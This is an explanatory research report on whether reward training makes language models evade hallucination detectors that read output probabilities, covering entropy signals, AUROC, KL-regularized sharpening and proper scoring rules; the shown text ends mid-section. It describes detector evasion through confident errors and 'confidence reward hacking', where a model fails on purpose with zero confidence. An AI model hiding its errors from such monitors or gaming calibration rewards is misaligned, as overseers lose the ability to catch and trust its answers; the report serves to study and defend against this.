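# Can language models learn to evade error detectors that read their output probabilities?

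## How detectors read a model's output probabilities

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its false statements, called hallucinations, are as fluent as its true ones. Checking every answer against an outside source is impractical, so researchers have looked for signs of error in the model itself. The probabilities the model computes for each possible next word are one of the signs that take the least extra computation to use. When these probabilities are spread over many words, the answer is more often wrong, and a detector can flag it for review.

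However, developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text, and each round of training changes those probabilities. If a round made the model look certain without making it right more often, the errors would remain but the detector would no longer flag them. How likely this is depends on what the detector measures and what the training rewards.

### From text to probabilities

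Language models handle text as tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If two tokens have equal logits and all other tokens have negligible probability, each gets 0.5. If one logit is higher by about 2.2, its token gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. Dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature, before applying the softmax changes these probabilities. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a temperature near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top token, while a very high one makes all tokens nearly equally likely. A temperature of 2 changes the 0.9/0.1 split to 0.75/0.25,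 and a temperature of 0.5 changes it to roughly 0.99/0.01. The model learns nothing from a change in temperature and its top token stays the same, but it looks much less or much more certain.

A logit-based detector is a rule that flags likely errors using only these output probabilities, without a reference text or a list of true facts. The detector can't work without the probabilities, which some companies that sell access to models don't share.

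### Four signals

The simplest signal is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model actually wrote. For an answer $s$ of $N$ tokens to a question $x$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Take an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are −0.11 and −0.69 and the average is −0.40, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.67. The averaging is there for long answers. The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows, and without the averaging a long answer would look doubtful merely for being long. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the same correction and admit that it has some practical success behind it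 but not much theory.

Token entropy takes in the whole next-token distribution and not just the token that came out:

$$h = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69 nats, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and a single certain token gives 0. Low entropy means that the model looks certain. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) explain that entropy should be related to truth because the context leaves only a few plausible tokens when the training data support an answer well, and the probability spreads out when support is thin. A detector still has to reduce a sequence of entropies to one score, and a plain average can hide an uncertain token. If a sentence of twenty tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats at one surname and 0 everywhere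 else, its mean entropy is only 0.03. Villani and colleagues' detector combines the mean with the highest value in the answer.

Both of these signals mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. One way round that is to put the question to the model. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had models propose an answer and then give a probability that the answer was true, a measure known as P(True). Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a stripped-down version. After the answer, a prompt asks whether it is correct and allows only Yes or No. The detector then takes the probabilities $c$ of those two tokens and normalizes them:

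$$\hat{c} = \frac{c(\text{Yes})}{c(\text{Yes}) + c(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" gets 0.6, "No" gets 0.2 and the remaining 0.2 goes to other tokens, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Here a low value signals a likely error. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of this division on seven tasks, some with this Yes/No question and some with a fixed menu of answers. It raised the average AUROC (a score, explained below, on which 0.5 is guessing) from 0.54 to 0.75 for Google's small Gemma-3-4B model, but made practically no difference for GLM-4-9B.

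The other way to get past wording is to compare meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which takes several sampled answers to one question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model makes that judgement. Adding up the probabilities inside each group $c$ gives a distribution over meanings, and the signal is its entropy:

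$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

For example, suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If a detector counts these as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If it merges the first two because they mean the same thing, their combined probability is 0.9 and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats.

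Where the probabilities are out of reach, counting will do. Farquhar and colleagues' discrete version uses the share of sampled answers that fall in each group, so ten answers that split 6/3/1 by meaning give

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

This version never reads a probability, so strictly speaking it is not logit-based. But its samples come from the same output distribution, so training that changes the distribution also changes this signal. Both versions need the second model to group the samples.

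Later results have made it less clear which signal works best. Farquhar and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for P(True). Villani and colleagues later tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on eight question sets and found that length-normalized entropy from a single answer beat semantic entropy on all eight, by margins from under 0.01 to about 0.15. The two teams used different models and labelled errors differently, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but they suggest that sampling ten answers isn't always worth the extra computation.

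None of the four signals can catch a model that is wrong in the same way every time. If ten samples out of ten name the same wrong city, semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for the right city. A wrong answer with low measured uncertainty is a confident error. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with something as irrelevant as the random seed. Villani and colleagues make the same point statistically. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of entropies, no test on entropies has any power to tell them apart. Training could therefore hurt a detector without adding any new errors, simply by turning errors with high measured uncertainty into confident ones.

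### Scoring a detector

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. It equals the fraction of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer scores higher. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) writes this as a sum over pairs, with a tie counting as half. If three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and three right ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 each score higher than all three right ones, and the one at 0.2 scores higher than only the 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect detector gets 1. Many papers describe the same number as the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

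That hand-made detector is about as good as real ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found most AUROC values between 0.70 and 0.85.

Calibration is a different property. It is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right: of all the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

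$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A detector can rank answers well and still have a high ECE. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.99 and gets 40 of them right, then gives another 50 a confidence of 0.90 and gets only 20 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.19 and 0.50, so the ECE is 0.345, while the AUROC is 0.71. Changing the 0.99 scores to 0.80 and the 0.90 scores to 0.40 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.71, because the answers stay in the same order. A detector can also be well calibrated but rank answers badly. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and scores every answer 0.6. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

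*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that temperature scaling preserves the order in which scores rank questions. This is true of a two-way score such as Yes/No confidence. When the score is entropy over a whole vocabulary, changing the temperature can reorder questions, because entropy also depends on how the probability is spread among the tokens below the top one. Temperature scaling became a standard way to correct calibration after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that image and text classifiers had become less well calibrated even as their accuracy improved.

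Real models can also rank answers well while being poorly calibrated. Xie and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.16 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its confidence scores were mostly near zero or one. The researchers then built a system that looks up documents whenever confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to 31%.

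If training halved the entropy of every answer, the AUROC would not change, but a detector that flags anything above 0.5 nats would raise far fewer alarms. Its owner could fix that by using a few hundred labelled answers to set a new threshold. A fall in AUROC is worse because entropy then separates wrong answers from right ones less reliably, and no new threshold can fix that. Outsiders rarely get the figures to tell whether the AUROC has fallen or only the entropy values have shifted. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

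### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example answers and raises the probability of each token in them. The loss is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the model's output distribution and $y$ is the example answer. If 70% of the examples continue one way and 30% another, this loss is lowest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Pretraining, the long first phase of training on raw text, uses the same loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that models fresh from pretraining are often well calibrated, even about the meaning of their answers, because a model that was 70% confident but right 60% of the time could reduce this loss by lowering its confidence.

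In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a separate network that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as comparing a sum with the known result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training with automatic checks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest stage of the standard training process.

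Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for it. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage $A_i$ makes answer $i$ more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the advantages are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. This calculation doesn't depend on how sure the model was. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the model learns nothing when all four answers get the same reward, even if all of them are wrong.

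Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the sampling loop and the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and minimize

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $g(y)$ is the gain in an answer's log-probability over the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model, whose weights stay fixed during training. The loss depends on how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one since training began. It does not tie the probability of either answer to how often such an answer is right.

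KL regularization is the usual brake on reinforcement learning. It subtracts from the reward a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving the output distribution away from the reference:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing divergence from the reference model. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the outputs from collapsing into a single high-reward answer. If the reference model gives two answers 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.368 nats, which equals the drop in entropy from 0.693 to 0.325. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, which does little to discourage this added certainty when a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

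### Three kinds of pressure, and what counts as evasion

Optimization pressure is any training objective that makes some outputs more likely because they score better. The objective usually doesn't include the detector's signal, but training can still change it. For example, if a developer rewards correct solutions to maths problems without considering entropy, training may still move probability onto answers the model already favoured (sharpening), which lowers the entropy.

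Other developers deliberately reward low uncertainty. They compute the reward from the model's own entropy or self-agreement, so they don't need an answer key. Yona and colleagues count the success of such rewards among the encouraging results in the field. This training pushes down the entropy that some detectors rely on, even though it isn't aimed at detectors.

The most direct pressure comes from including a detector's score in the reward, so that an answer gets a higher reward when the detector doesn't flag it. A developer might do this simply to reduce hallucinations. The detector might be one of the four signals above or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. An experiment on one of these pressures is weak evidence about the other two, and people who argue about whether "training breaks detectors" often mean different ones.

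Evasion here means that training has made a detector worse at finding a model's errors without a matching fall in errors. It does not imply intent, since a model can evade a detector that played no part in its training simply because its probabilities changed. Villani and colleagues raise a separate risk, that people who know how an entropy detector works might write false text designed to avoid detection.

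A model can also lower the alarm rate by making fewer errors or declining to answer, so a drop in alarms is not in itself a bad sign. Suppose that before training, a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the detector flags 200 of those errors. The table shows three hypothetical outcomes for the 300 wrong answers after training. It leaves out false alarms on right answers.

| | Wrong answers given | Flagged | Not flagged |
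|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Model makes fewer errors | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Model declines where it hesitates | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Evasion | 300 | 60 | 240 |

The number of alarms falls by half or more in every row after the first, but the user receives more unflagged errors than before only in the last row. In the row for declining, the model has stopped answering 150 of the questions on which the detector used to catch its errors. The remaining errors are mostly confident ones, so the share that the detector catches drops from two thirds to one third. A study that scored only the answered questions could easily mistake this drop for evasion. Learning new facts can have the same effect if the model used to hesitate over them, so it is safer to count unflagged errors per question asked.

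Declining to answer when unsure also loses correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, it lost about 28%. Few developers want to lose that many, and the usual tests give them no reason to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on earlier work, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help the score.

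## What theory predicts when training rewards certainty

Low output probabilities can warn of errors only if a model's probabilities are related to how often it is right. Pretraining doesn't target this relationship, but models often have it right after pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that is part theorem and part conjecture. The theorem covers cross-entropy training but not reward-based training.

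### Why hesitation tracks error at all

The model in the earlier example is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer that has its favoured meaning by 0.643, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, lowers its confidence to 60% and its cross-entropy loss by 0.023 nats on average.

Nakkiran and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind lowers its cross-entropy loss on those questions, a property called local loss optimality. Such an adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer with the most likely meaning by a factor $e^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ depends only on the model's confidence. Confidence here is the total probability of that meaning.

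For one confidence level at a time, a few lines of calculus show why (their own proof is more general). Let $c$ be the confidence and $a$ the share of right answers. The adjustment adds $\tau$ to the log-odds and produces a new confidence $q$. The part of the loss that changes is

$$L(\tau) = -a\log q - (1-a)\log(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\tau} = q - a$$

Before any adjustment, $q = c$, so the slope is $c - a$, which is the calibration gap. A small step in the right direction lowers the loss unless the gap is zero, in which case no step helps because the curve is convex. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) has a similar result for a cruder adjustment that rescales every answer above a probability threshold, where the size of the slope again equals the miscalibration.

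This does not prove that any real model reaches such an optimum. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to show that, and they call both conjectures. The first is that pretraining leaves no easy improvements to the loss. They support it with an earlier theorem showing that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments.

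The second is that the adjustment is easy for a language model. Because the model writes one token at a time, it has to change its very first token probabilities to make every answer that means "Paris" less likely, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could do this if the model can already predict, at each point in the answer, how likely it is to end up at its favoured meaning. They don't prove that training will find such a circuit. They expect calibration to fail when a model reasons at length before answering, because it usually can't predict its final answer at the start. They also expect it to fail on sets of questions that, as a whole, differ from the training text, such as collections of popular misconceptions.

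A detector also needs the model's confidence to differ between questions. A calibrated model might answer 1,000 questions, half with confidence 0.60 and half with 0.90. It would get 300 of the first half right and 450 of the second, so 200 of its 250 errors would be in the less confident half. A detector that reads these confidences would have an AUROC of 0.70, at the low end of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published work.

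### Why a reward gives no such guarantee

The equivalence depends on the cross-entropy loss. Consider questions that a model can't tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A probability $q$, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the average

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which keeps rising until $q = 1$. Always answering A earns the most, although A is still wrong 40% of the time. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses among fixed options, notes that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise expects overconfidence from it. Nakkiran and colleagues are more guarded. They see no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, a prediction that their tests of released models mostly bear out, but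 their theory doesn't rule it out.

KL regularization holds the model back from this extreme, and the resulting optimum has an exact formula. Training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Define a new distribution $\pi^*$ by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

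Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting that back into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls this solution classical.

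By the formula, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. On the questions above, the average rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the factor is $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If the reference model is calibrated and gives A a probability of 0.60, the optimum gives A 0.65 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.92 when $\beta = 0.1$. These values are calculated, not measured, but they show that a model can become overconfident even with an accurate answer key and a calibrated starting point.

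*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, so the penalty keeps the model from collapsing to a single output. This is little help to a detector, because with $\beta = 0.1$ an answer with a calibrated probability of 0.90 ends up above 0.9999, which ten samples are very unlikely to distinguish from 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty opposes but doesn't remove. Ideally, correctness training would produce the original model restricted to valid answers, with their relative probabilities intact. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that if the network can't represent that distribution, a small $\beta$ tends to push it towards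 a handful of outputs instead.

Some reinforcement learning runs have no KL penalty, including those in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

### The sharpening theorem

Training with an answer key makes a wrong answer less probable if the model can distinguish it from the right one, but without a key, nothing corrects it. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse rewards that come only from the model's own outputs. Their main case is majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and every answer that agrees with the most frequent one gets a reward of 1. The most frequent answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

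Let $p$ be the total probability of the majority answer. The KL-regularized optimum, with the current model as the reference, gives

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the steps continue and the majority answer stays the same, its probability converges to 1. He et al. call this sharpening the initial distribution. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) had already used "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards responses it is more certain of.

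The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes. This almost always holds with very many samples, and He and colleagues saw no change in a check with 1,024 samples per step. The assumption is less reliable with fewer samples. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, eight samples will give the less likely answer a majority 17% of the time and produce a tie another 23% of the time. An unlucky run of votes could then make the model more certain of the answer that was initially less likely.

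It also assumes, in the appendix proof, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that step's optimum. The main text requires only that the majority answer's probability increases at every step, which isn't enough, since a rising sequence can level off below 1. The stated rate of convergence, $e^{-1/\beta}$, is exact only if every update reaches that step's optimum. At $\beta = 1$, near the end of training, it takes about 15 updates that each cover a tenth of the distance to make as much progress as one full update.

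The theorem's most important condition is that the reference is the model at the start of each step, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in each step but not in total. Zhang's training method similarly penalizes distance from whichever version of the model generated the samples. If the reference instead stays fixed at the original model, the odds increase once by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and then stop. At $\beta = 1$, an answer with probability 0.60 would settle at 0.80.

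He and colleagues extend the argument to other rewards based on a model's own certainty, in what they describe as a proof sketch. It relies on more probable answers always getting higher rewards. This holds if the reward is the answer's probability, but can fail if the reward is low token entropy, which they also include. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A has two possible continuations, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while B has only one. The most probable complete answer starts with A and has probability 0.54, but its average token entropy is 0.50 nats. The answer starting with B has probability 0.10 and an average entropy of 0.16 nats, so it gets a higher reward. Rewarding low entropy still favours answers generated with little uncertainty along the way, but these may not include the answer that was most probable before training.

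Even where the theorem holds, not every signal falls to zero, because different wordings of the majority answer keep their relative probabilities in the limit. In the earlier example about the capital of France, complete sharpening removes "London" and leaves "Paris" and "It's Paris" at 0.56 and 0.44. Semantic entropy falls from 0.33 nats to zero, while the entropy over whole answers falls only from 0.94 to 0.69 nats. The remaining entropy reflects only uncertainty about wording, which is useless for finding errors.

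### Three steps of sharpening

The example below shows the effect on detectors by applying He and colleagues' update rule to two questions invented for this report, with $\beta = 1$ and every step reaching its optimum. On each question, the model favours one of two answers, and each step multiplies the favoured answer's odds by about 2.72. The samples columns give the chance that ten independent samples all name the favoured answer.

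| Steps | First question: probability | Entropy (nats) | Ten samples agree | Second question: probability | Entropy (nats) | Ten samples agree | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0.6% | 0.900 | 0.325 | 35% | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.496 | 11% | 0.961 | 0.166 | 67% | 0.158 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.285 | 42% | 0.985 | 0.077 | 86% | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 0.142 | 72% | 0.9945 | 0.034 | 95% | 0.027 |

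The calculation is the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. If the favoured answer to the first question is wrong, three steps turn an error with visible uncertainty into a confident one. Ten samples will then usually all give the wrong answer, so the semantic entropy computed from them will be zero.

However, the second question ranks above the first throughout. The same three steps can be applied to the 1,000 questions from before, half of which start at 0.60 and half at 0.90. The model's favoured answers don't change, so 250 of them are still wrong. Every question that started at 0.90 still ranks above every question that started at 0.60, so a detector with access to the exact probabilities still has an AUROC of 0.70.

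A detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 nats does much worse. At first it flags all 500 less confident answers, including 200 of the 250 errors, but after one step their entropy falls to 0.496 nats, so it flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 nats after three steps would catch the same 200 errors.

When a detector relies on samples, a new threshold can't separate questions whose scores are tied. Semantic entropy from ten samples starts with an AUROC of 0.68 on these questions, a little below the exact figure because of sampling noise, and falls to 0.55 after three steps. The underlying probabilities still differ between questions, but it takes more samples to detect the difference. A hundred samples would contain an average of about 3.2 dissenting answers for a question at 0.968 and about 0.55 for one at 0.9945.

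The developer may notice only the improvement in accuracy. If the alternative answer is right whenever the favoured one is wrong, a single sampled answer is right 67% of the time before the three steps and 74% afterwards. The gain is real, because the model picks its favoured answer more often and that answer is usually right. But the model's average confidence has risen much more, from 0.75 to 0.98.

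Training with an answer key shows signs of the same pattern. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Damani and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer tokens after correctness-only training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The AUROC was 0.72 and the calibration error 0.36, so the probabilities ranked answers tolerably well but were far too high. They give no figures for this signal before training, so it is unclear whether its AUROC fell. They attribute the high probabilities to the model's reasoning rather than to sharpening. The model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens are highly predictable by the time it writes the answer out.

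### When the ranking fails too

The AUROC stayed the same because the same increasing function applied to every question, which kept them in order. For the probability of the favoured answer, the ranking can therefore fail only if scores become tied or different questions shift by different amounts.

Ties come from small samples, as described above, or from rounding. A detector that stores probabilities to two decimal places would record 0.99 for many answers whose probabilities used to be far apart.

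Unequal shifts can do more harm. Suppose the less confident questions resemble the training set and go through all three steps, rising to 0.968, while the more confident ones stay at 0.90. The order reverses, and the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.30, worse than guessing. Unequal shifts can also be harmless. Under the correctness reward, the log-odds of a calibrated 0.60 answer rise by $0.2/\beta$ and those of a 0.90 answer by $0.8/\beta$, so the answer more likely to be correct moves further ahead. Only experiments can show which pattern a given training run will produce on questions outside its training set.

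When the score is entropy, even a uniform shift can reorder questions, just as a change of temperature can. For example, the 0.60 question has one alternative, while in a second question the favoured answer has 0.70 and five others have 0.06 each. The second question starts with higher entropy, 1.09 nats against 0.67, but after three identical steps its entropy is lower, 0.135 against 0.142. If the model was initially calibrated, this reversal helps, because the 0.70 answer is more likely to be right.

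### Hiding errors without finding them

A model can evade a detector without recognizing its own errors and disguising them, as the 1,000 questions show. Before training, ten samples agree completely on about 177 questions, and about 19 of those answers (11%) are wrong. After three steps, they agree completely on about 834 questions, and about 192 of those answers (23%) are wrong. That is close to the 25% error rate over all the questions, so complete agreement is now almost no evidence that an answer is right.

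The reward behind this pushed all answers towards certainty, whether right or wrong, which made errors hard to find because the right answers looked just the same. If every answer had exactly the same score, the AUROC would be 0.5, even if the model had information about which answers were wrong. An AUROC well below 0.5 requires the scores of right and wrong answers to shift differently. That difference could come from some information about correctness or, as in the example of unequal shifts, from an accident of which questions the training covered.

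### Rewards that favour honest confidence

The trouble so far lies in what the reward pays for. A developer can also pay for accurate confidence, using a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring a probability so that the true probability gets the best average score. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Used as a reward, it carries a minus sign. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

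$$-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

as *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) sets out. Only the first term depends on the confidence, and it is best at $q = p$. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, a confidence of 0.6 earns −0.24 on average and a confidence of 1 earns −0.40. This is the opposite of the correctness reward, under which extra certainty costs nothing.

On its own, however, the Brier score has a perverse solution. A model can write an obviously wrong answer, give it zero confidence, and earn a perfect score of 0. Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding the correctness reward:

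$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

where $o$ is the outcome. With honest confidence, the average comes to $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability. Their theorem establishes both parts. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't work in the same role. An answer that is right 60% of the time would earn $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average, less than the 0 available for a deliberate error with zero confidence.

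Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this kind of deliberate failure confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards rule it out. Let a right answer with confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one $g(c)$. The reward is safe, in a weak sense that allows indifference, if and only if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

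for every $c$ between 0 and 1, and a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. The equality makes honest confidence optimal, and the other conditions remove the incentive to fail on purpose. The plain correctness reward passes, but only because both derivatives are zero: it doesn't encourage failure, and it doesn't care what confidence the model states. Strictly safe rewards need the ratio to be below zero.

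If the Brier term counts $k$ times as much as correctness, the average reward with honest confidence is $p - kp(1-p)$. At $k = 2$, an answer with a 20% chance of being right has an average reward of −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0, so the model does better on hard questions by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues find that the combined reward avoids this problem only up to $k = 1$.

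They also connect these rewards to exams with penalties for guessing. If a right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Averaging such exams over many thresholds gives a safe reward for stated confidence. Weighting the thresholds by $2(1-t)$ gives exactly Damani and colleagues' formula.

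In these schemes, the model writes its confidence as a number after the answer, and the reward applies to that number. The probabilities of the answer's own tokens can still sharpen, because the reward doesn't tie them to accuracy. The training might therefore not help a detector that reads token entropy, though it would help one that reads the stated number.

*SanSi* and *Narrow Decision Models* describe a reward that acts on the output probabilities themselves. The model samples an option $a$ from a fixed list, and the reward is $o_a - p_a$, which is 1 or 0 for being right or wrong minus the probability the model gave that option. A lucky guess at 0.2 earns 0.8, a right answer at 0.9 earns 0.1, and a wrong answer at 0.9 loses 0.9. Holding each sampled reward fixed, as policy-gradient training does, the average update is

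$$\sum_a p_a\,(o_a - p_a)\,\nabla\log p_a = \sum_a (o_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\sum_a (p_a - o_a)^2$$

This is half the negative gradient of the Brier score. On the questions where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, training therefore moves the probability of A towards 0.6, whereas the correctness reward moves it towards 1. The derivation works for a short list of options whose probabilities the model can compute directly. For an open-ended answer, the relevant probability is the total over all wordings with the same meaning, which a developer could only estimate by sampling.

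## Observations of released models

The theory gives a reason to expect calibrated answers after pretraining but not after training on rewards. Released models allow an easy first check because several developers publish versions from before and after the later training. The base model has had only pretraining, while the instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests, usually through supervised fine-tuning and then some form of preference or reward training. No developer is known to have trained any of the models below against an error detector, so any loss of signal is a side effect of training for something else.

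### Calibration before and after tuning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of maths problems (the grade-school GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each model answered each question 50 times. They took the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence, and marked the model correct if that answer was right. This measure doesn't use logits, but the samples come from the same distribution that a logit-based detector uses.

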